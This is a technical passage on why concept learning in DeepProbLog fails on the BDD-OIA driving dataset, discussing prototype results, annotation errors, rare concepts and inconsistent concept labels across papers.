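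Combining remedies can help, as the 2023 results showed, but some of them conflict. Smoothing keeps the network uncertain about its concepts, while concept labels and reconstruction reward certainty.

### Why BDD-OIA is so hard

On BDD-OIA, prototypes reduced DeepProbLog's collapse score from 0.82 to 0.35 and raised its concept F1 from 8% to 16%, but the F1 gain is smaller than the standard deviation of either F1 score. Label F1 fell from about 60% to 41%. Even the improved concept F1 is low compared with the 34% to 44% that other papers report for DeepProbLog without any concept labels, though they used a different extractor.

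Part of the difficulty is that annotators marked the reasons for an action, not everything in view. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames in which pedestrians cross the road in front of a stopped car. The first has the annotation "person", but the second does not, because a red light had already stopped the car. A network that correctly detects the pedestrians in both frames is counted as wrong on the second. This is a direct problem for prototypes, because images with and without the "person" annotation can look almost the same and so are unlikely to form separate clusters.

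Some frames also lack the evidence for their labels. In one example, the annotation gives a rider as the reason for stopping, but the rider is already far away and only the earlier part of the video explains the label. Other frames are labeled both "move forward" and "stop", which the rules forbid, so no assignment of concepts can fit both labels.

Many concepts are also rare. In the 16,080 training frames, the most common concept occurs 5,478 times and the rarest 100 times. On average, a concept is present in about 12% of frames, so a network that always predicted "absent" would be right about 88% of the time. With prototypes, concept accuracy was 60%.

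Even the names of the concepts are uncertain. The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues lists very few annotations for the reasons to turn left, while Andolfi and Giunchiglia list similarly small numbers for the reasons to turn right. Their table also lists riders as obstacles in 23% of frames and cars in only 1%, which seems implausible for city traffic. Some names are probably on the wrong columns in at least one of the papers.

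The usual ways of making the problem easier do not work well on street scenes. Factorisation would require separating the objects, and automatic detectors introduce errors. Reconstruction would also need outlines of the objects. In the prototype experiments, each concept had its own extractor, but all 21 extractors received the same description of the whole frame. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave an ordinary DeepProbLog model the same concept labels, its concepts became worse as they added more frames without these labels.

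Song and Hoehndorf avoid some of these problems by testing on a version of BDD-OIA with six checked concepts and only two actions. The concept annotations in SDD-OIA, the synthetic driving set, are correct by construction, so if prototypes also failed there, bad annotations could not be the explanation.
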